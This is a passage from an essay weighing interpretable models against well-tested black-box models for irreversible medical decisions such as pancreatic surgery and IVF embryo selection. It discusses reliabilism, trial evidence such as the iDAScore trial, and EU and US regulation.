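The apartment experiments raise the possibility that a readable model lowers d, so that people catch fewer errors when they see how the model works. In that case irreversibility counts against the readable model, because the formula multiplies d by the harm of a mistaken treatment. If a tree lowered d by 0.05 and left a unchanged, the result would be worse by 0.025 units per flagged patient when that harm is 1, and by 0.15 when it is 6. Premise 1 therefore strengthens the argument for trees only if premise 5 is true.

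Experienced doctors may have both a higher d and a higher a, so experience may not answer the question either. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced ones. But in the endoscopy study, when a doctor's first diagnosis and the suggestion were both correct, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch to a wrong diagnosis.

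All of these estimates come from settings far removed from an irreversible decision. The apartment participants earned between $1 and $2.50 and had nothing to lose by being wrong. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues diagnosed patients on paper, and even a real patient wrongly treated for pneumonia can usually stop the antibiotics. Before removing a pancreas, a surgeon can consult colleagues, repeat the scan or take a biopsy, which should raise d whatever model the hospital uses. But real doctors may be more tired and hurried than volunteers, which would lower d.

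The experiments were also short. In the first apartment experiment, people saw ten practice apartments and then twelve more, whereas a surgeon might use the same tree for years. The simple formula's one clear advantage was that people could better predict its output. That ability could become more useful as the surgeon sees which of a model's predictions turn out to be wrong. But even years of use would provide little of that feedback for decisions about life support, or for others where acting on a prediction makes it hard to find out whether it was wrong.

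## Whether proven accuracy is enough without understanding

None of the experiments described so far shows that clinicians catch more errors because they can read a model. This helps the case for reliabilism, the view that proper testing can take the place of understanding. Grote credits the philosopher Alex John London with the first statement of this view for medical machine learning. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, also discuss London's argument, which comes down to four premises:

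1. Doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons, and they are right to.
2. What justifies these treatments is evidence that patients do better with them.
3. Medicine knows too little about causes for explanations to be a safer guide than trials.
4. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so anyone who prefers it must show a benefit that makes up for this.

London concludes that hospitals should judge a classifier as they judge a drug, preferably through randomised trials that measure patient outcomes. London calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if there is no proof that it benefits patients.

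### The comparison with drugs

The usual examples for the first premise are aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such examples count heavily against a ban on black boxes. But the examples show only that doctors may use something they don't understand, not that understanding is worthless when they can choose between two options.

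Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out two differences between aspirin and a classifier. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Nobody designed how aspirin acts on the body, but developers decide how an algorithm works. A hospital can deal with the first difference by not updating the model. The second is harder to dismiss because it means developers could have tried to build a model people can follow.

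The comparison is even weaker when a decision is irreversible. If a patient responds badly to lithium, the doctor can change the dose or stop the drug, so giving the drug is partly a way to test whether it suits the patient. A surgeon cannot undo the removal of a pancreas, so the decision to operate has to rest entirely on evidence collected beforehand.

The third premise, however, is stronger when decisions are irreversible. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made a recurrence less likely. Any surgeon could have given this explanation, and it would have sounded sensible. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. By then, removing the extra tissue had permanently injured many women for no benefit. A tree with two or three plausible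 questions could inspire the same misplaced confidence if nobody tested it.

### Faults that only a trial's victims would reveal

A reliabilist can also answer the pneumonia case. The model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death was right about outcomes under the usual care. Using it to decide who could safely go home would have been a mistake, and a trial of that use would have exposed it.

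A trial could have exposed the model's error about asthma only through the deaths of patients. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to the model, 100 of them have asthma, and sending these 100 home raises their risk of death from 5% to 15%. Ten more people would die, raising the death rate in the whole group by only one percentage point. This increase would probably go undetected in a trial with 1,000 patients in each group unless someone compared the patients with asthma separately. A hospital might first run the model while doctors ignore its output, but this would not reveal the error, because the patients with asthma would still go to intensive care and their risk of death would stay at 5%.

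Because the rule was readable, the problem was found before anyone was sent home. For irreversible decisions, this is a good reason to audit a model before a trial, whether or not doctors can catch errors at the bedside, but the audit should not replace the trial.

### Trust based on a track record

Randomised trials are slow, and some reliabilists accept other evidence. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism. On this view, people may believe a program's results if the program produces trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of reliability:

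- verification and validation, which compare the program's output with known solutions and with real data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe that a dose is correct because the program has proved reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

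Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with a second program only moves the problem, because a doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to LIME and Grad-CAM, but it does not affect a small tree, which makes the prediction itself. Their only challenge to interpretable models is to ask whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI, which is the dispute about accuracy again. They still count transparency as a further sign of reliability, and in one place call it "necessary, although not sufficient". Véliz and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability does not require transparency.

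A track record is useful only if people can see the failures in it. When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, the patient's death appears to confirm the prognosis. Véliz and colleagues describe a similar problem in cancer surgery. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have harmed the patient, the pathologist finds a tumour and the hospital records a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, and not the signs Durán and Jongsma list, can reveal that an algorithm is causing overtreatment. Irreversibility therefore weakens computational reliabilism more than it weakens London's version, which requires trials.

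Even where pathologists can recognise a mistake, they do so after the operation. Suppose 80% of a classifier's flags are right until the hospital buys a new scanner, and only 50% afterwards. Out of ten flagged patients who have surgery, about five will turn out to be healthy, compared with two before. At the old error rate, five or more mistakes in ten operations would occur about 3% of the time, so the hospital would have good reason to be suspicious by then. But about three more healthy people would already have lost an organ than at the old rate.

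Véliz and colleagues give an example of how a model can become outdated. A toxic factory makes cancers more severe in one postcode, and an algorithm learns to associate that postcode with severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may go on rating doubtful scans from that postcode as severe. Anyone who knew about the factory could see the postcode question in a tree and remove it, but a hospital using a black box would have to notice the pattern in the results.

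### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result, but they call this justification "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Doctors could cite safety for either of two responses. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

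The treatment threshold illustrates this gap. The classifier supplies the probability of disease, but the threshold depends on the benefit of treatment and the harm of a mistake, which vary by patient. In the earlier example, a doctor could be fully justified in believing that the chance of disease was 27%, but that chance justified only a treatment that doctors could stop, not an irreversible one.

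A program that outputs only "operate" combines the two steps, using a threshold its developers chose. Véliz and colleagues warn that a patient offered chemotherapy by a black box cannot tell whether the recommendation assumes, for example, that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma propose instead that the program rank several suitable treatments and give information about their risks, which the doctor then discusses with the patient. A black box can do this as well as a tree can if its probabilities are accurate.

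Grote objects that Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism sets no standard for how accurate or robust a medical program has to be. Their formal definition compares a reliable program with an unreliable one, so a program could pass by being slightly better than a poor predecessor. A surgeon needs to know whether the chance of disease is above the threshold, and an improvement from 20% to 25% would not help if the threshold is 40%.

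### What follows if explanations fail

Because post-hoc explanations have weaknesses, Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) see the same weaknesses but disagree with her conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that current explanation methods cannot support decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing black-box models thoroughly, both where the models were developed and elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations.

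Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, take a similar position. They call what a doctor gains from a post-hoc explanation "ersatz understanding", because the explanation may have little to do with how the black box reached its output. They also think the explanation can do harm, because people like to turn fragments into a story, and a simple story can make them overconfident. This objection is stronger when an operation can't be reversed, since false confidence then does more harm. It is a reason to remove the explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital should then use a tree or a black box with no explanation.

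Babic and colleagues argue that whether proven accuracy is enough depends on the task. They think accuracy matters more than understanding for a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms. But they would use an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, to decide which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines, because fairness requires that patients competing for a machine be able to know the rules in advance. The decision is also irreversible, since a patient who is refused dialysis may die, but Babic and colleagues do not base their argument on this.

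They also suggest letting people change the inputs and see how the output changes. Their example is a decision aid for parents and doctors deciding whether to resuscitate a baby born at the limit of viability. It lets the parents see how each uncertainty changes the balance of risks and benefits. This is the method of rerunning the model discussed earlier with LIME.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials instead of explanations, at least for riskier devices. Regulators rarely asked for them at the time. Most medical AI devices had reached the American market through a route that requires a device only to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A hospital that buys an approved black box therefore cannot assume that it has the evidence needed under reliabilism.

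### Justifying the decision instead of the computation

Some philosophers think that both sides ask the wrong question, and that a program should justify its recommendation using medical evidence and the patient's own priorities, even if it reached the recommendation in some other way. A patient about to have her pancreas removed wants to know whether the operation is right for her, and the path through a tree doesn't tell her. The path may show that her duct is wider than 5 mm, which is only a sign correlated with cancer. A second program, such as a language model, could write the justification for a black box.

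A good justification is useful in irreversible decisions because it might remind the surgeon of a fact that counts against operating, such as the patient's wish to avoid insulin injections above almost anything else. The surgeon can check that fact before the operation without knowing anything about the classifier.

The danger is that a language model can write persuasive cases both for removing a pancreas and for leaving it in place. Defenders of the proposal reply that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a bad inference, which an expert may spot. How often experts would spot the error is an empirical question, like premise 5, and over-reliance on wrong suggestions is a reason to doubt that they would do so often.

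A justification can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose a network flags a patient because of a printed marker on the scan, and the second program then lists her weight loss and blood values. If these findings do justify surgery, this patient is no worse off. But the hospital will not learn that the network relied on the marker, and the next patient with a marker may be healthy. Justifications may help with single decisions, but they can't replace an audit of the model.

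### Another hospital, another patient

Grote's main objection to London is that test results for classifiers apply less reliably in new settings than test results for drugs. If a drug trial includes people like a hospital's own patients, doctors often assume that the drug will have about the same effect there, though philosophers dispute how safe this assumption is. A classifier's performance can change even between two hospitals in the same city, because they use different cameras, label their data differently or treat different people. Grote mentions a network that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during training, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable for the network.

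That failure was at least visible, since the staff knew they had no result and could take another photograph. A network that gives a confident wrong answer is more dangerous. When treatment is reversible, a hospital can discover such errors by using the network carefully for a few months. When the treatment is surgery, it should first test the network on its own past patients. Reliabilists can accept this requirement for both networks and trees, so Grote's objection adds a condition to their view without refuting it.

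Grote also argues that good average performance does not guarantee a reliable result for an individual patient. Suppose 80% of a classifier's flags for pancreatic cancer are right, but only 30% are right among patients with chronic pancreatitis, a long-lasting inflammation that can look like cancer on a scan. These patients make up a tenth of those flagged. A surgeon who relies on the average would operate on all of these patients.

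With the earlier values, operating on a patient with pancreatitis is worth 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.5 units. If doctors could reverse the treatment, so that a mistake did 1 unit of harm instead of 6, treating the same patient would be worth 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.0 units. The average would then lead to the right decision in both groups. Irreversibility strengthens Grote's objection because it raises the threshold, so more groups of patients fall below it.

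A trial can report results separately for patients with pancreatitis if it includes enough of them, but not for every rare combination of conditions. The percentages in a tree's leaves are also averages, but a surgeon can see whether the tree splits on pancreatitis. If it doesn't, the surgeon knows that the percentage in the leaf mixes patients with and without the condition. With a black box, the surgeon would have to change the entry for pancreatitis, if there is one, and rerun the model to see whether the condition affects the prediction.

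### Whether a preference for accuracy can cost lives

Hatherley and colleagues agree that less accurate models put patients at risk. But they turn London's charge around, arguing that preferring highly accurate black boxes to less accurate interpretable systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", because a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output.

One of their reasons is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. They cite research suggesting that people are more prone to it when an algorithm seems opaque. Suppose a black box finds 90 of 100 sick patients, but doctors ignore 20% of its flags, so 72 get treated. If a tree found only 80 but doctors ignored just 5% of its flags, 76 would get treated.

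Aversion does less damage when a mistaken treatment is irreversible. In the earlier example, where half of the flagged patients were sick, acting on a flag gained 1.5 units on average if a mistake did 6 units of harm, and 4.0 units if a mistake did 1. Doctors who ignored a fifth of the flags at random would lose 0.3 units per flagged patient in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The loss is smaller in the first case because the unnecessary operations they avoided would have done more harm. Hatherley and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for reversible treatments, at least where half of the flags are wrong.

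They also point out that doctors do not always want the most accurate program. In one study they describe, some pathologists wanted the AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. PANDA is used in this way when it flags a patient for further tests. The tests are mostly reversible, and the surgeon decides later, with more information, whether to operate. A hospital could reasonably judge PANDA's first flag by its accuracy and ask for more understanding only when someone proposes to remove an organ.

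Patients may value interpretability differently from doctors. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study with citizens' juries, in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban black boxes, and they think it will often be uncertain in advance which system would benefit patients more. That uncertainty is an argument for London's trials, as long as they compare a black box with an interpretable model and measure patient outcomes.

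### Choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a useful test case because people have argued for interpretable models in IVF and have also run a large trial of a black box. A clinic fertilises several eggs, lets the embryos grow for about five days and chooses one to transfer to the woman's womb. Embryologists traditionally grade the embryos by appearance. Newer programs rank them from images or time-lapse videos, usually with deep networks.

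In *Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection*, Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021) argue for transparency. When they wrote, nobody had published a randomised trial of an AI program for embryo selection. Existing studies showed that programs could tell good embryos from poor ones, but clinics need help choosing between embryos of similar quality. They also worried that black boxes might work badly for other populations, misrepresent patients' values and leave nobody responsible for a poor choice. A network could, for instance, learn to prefer embryos of one sex if these tended to grow faster, and the parents would not know. Afnan and colleagues recommended both interpretable models and randomised trials, so they did not treat understanding as a substitute for testing.

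Three years later, Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024) published the trial in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*. They randomly assigned 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. A deep-learning program called iDAScore chose the embryo for half of them, while embryologists chose for the rest by grading the embryos and following a fixed order of priority.

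| | iDAScore | Standard assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 533 | 533 |
| Clinical pregnancies | 248 (46.5%) | 257 (48.2%) |

The trial was designed to show that the program was at most 5 percentage points worse than the standard method. The program was 1.7 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better. It failed the test because the interval extended beyond the 5-point limit, although the trial did not show that the program was worse. The program took about 20 seconds per patient, compared with about three and a half minutes for the standard method.

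A reliabilist can say that the trial worked as intended, since it did not prove equal performance for a program that had looked promising in earlier tests. A defender of interpretable models can say that a readable procedure was competitive with a deep network on images, where premise 4 is usually weakest. The procedure was not fully transparent, though, because embryologists assigned the grades using their trained visual judgment.

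The trial also shows how much evidence reliabilism can require. If the two methods were equally good, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 1,570 women in each group, about three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of showing that the program was at most 5 points worse. Every major change to the program could raise the question again.

How irreversible the choice is depends on what happens to the other embryos. Suppose a couple has two embryos, one with a 50% chance of leading to a birth and the other with a 40% chance. The clinic transfers one and freezes the other for a second attempt. If 5% of frozen embryos do not survive thawing, the couple's overall chance is 69.0% when the clinic starts with the better embryo and 68.5% when it starts with the worse one. A wrong ranking lowers their chance by half a percentage point and, in some cases, leads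 to a failed transfer and months of waiting. If the clinic discards the better embryo, their chance falls to 40%.

A delay of months can matter for an older woman, and some couples give up after one failed transfer. A successful first transfer also determines which child is born. But discarding embryos is the main irreversible decision affecting the chance of having a child. The trial provides little evidence about that decision, because nobody can observe whether a discarded embryo would have led to a birth. A clinic could use a fast black box to choose which embryo to transfer first and a stricter, readable rule to choose which ones to discard.

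### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin has suggested two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger rule would forbid using a black box when an interpretable model with the same accuracy exists. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The stronger rule conflicts with reliabilism less than it seems to, because London objects to giving up accuracy, which isn't necessary when two models are equally accurate. The rule is hard to apply, though, because a regulator can know that an equally accurate tree exists only if someone has built it. Hatherley and colleagues report that Rudin would ban black boxes unless someone demonstrates that no interpretable model can match them. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't test every possible model. "The same accuracy" also needs a definition, since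 two models with the same overall accuracy can differ in the cancers they miss.

The weaker rule would give hospitals the figures they need to decide whether a tree's readability is worth the accuracy it loses. But a developer who wants to sell a black box has little reason to build a good tree for comparison. One quick run of a greedy program such as CART could make trees look worse than they are. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to release the data to an independent group, where privacy law allows, or to include an optimal tree and a scoring system in the comparison.

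Neither proposal singles out irreversible decisions. A regulator could limit enforcement costs by applying the stronger rule only to these decisions, where hospitals learn about mistakes too late to undo them.

### What the law requires

No rule in the GDPR, the EU's AI Act or the FDA's guidance on decision support requires hospitals to choose an interpretable model over a black box.

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The often-cited right to an explanation of the individual decision comes from recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this difference by ruling that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a program actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is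 not enough.

The court also decided in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a hospital might come under Article 22 if its surgeons nearly always follow a classifier, even if a person approves each operation. No court has settled this for surgery.

The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A developer could try to meet all three with a well-tested black box, clear instructions and a tool for interpreting the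 output.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage but not programs that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whose surgeon relied on a cancer detector could not use this right. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law covers only human patients, so a program that selects cattle for slaughter would not count as a medical device.

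In the United States, interpretability affects whether a program counts as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance of January 2026 on clinical decision support interprets a 2016 law. Under that law, some software for health professionals is not a device if the professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exclusion, so a program like PANDA is a device however well doctors understand it.

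A small tree that works from typed-in measurements could be exempt from FDA clearance, at least for decisions that are not urgent, and its developer would then not have to prove to the agency that it is accurate. The 2010 recommendation to remove pancreatic cysts larger than 3 cm would be very easy to review, yet it was a poor guide to who needed surgery.
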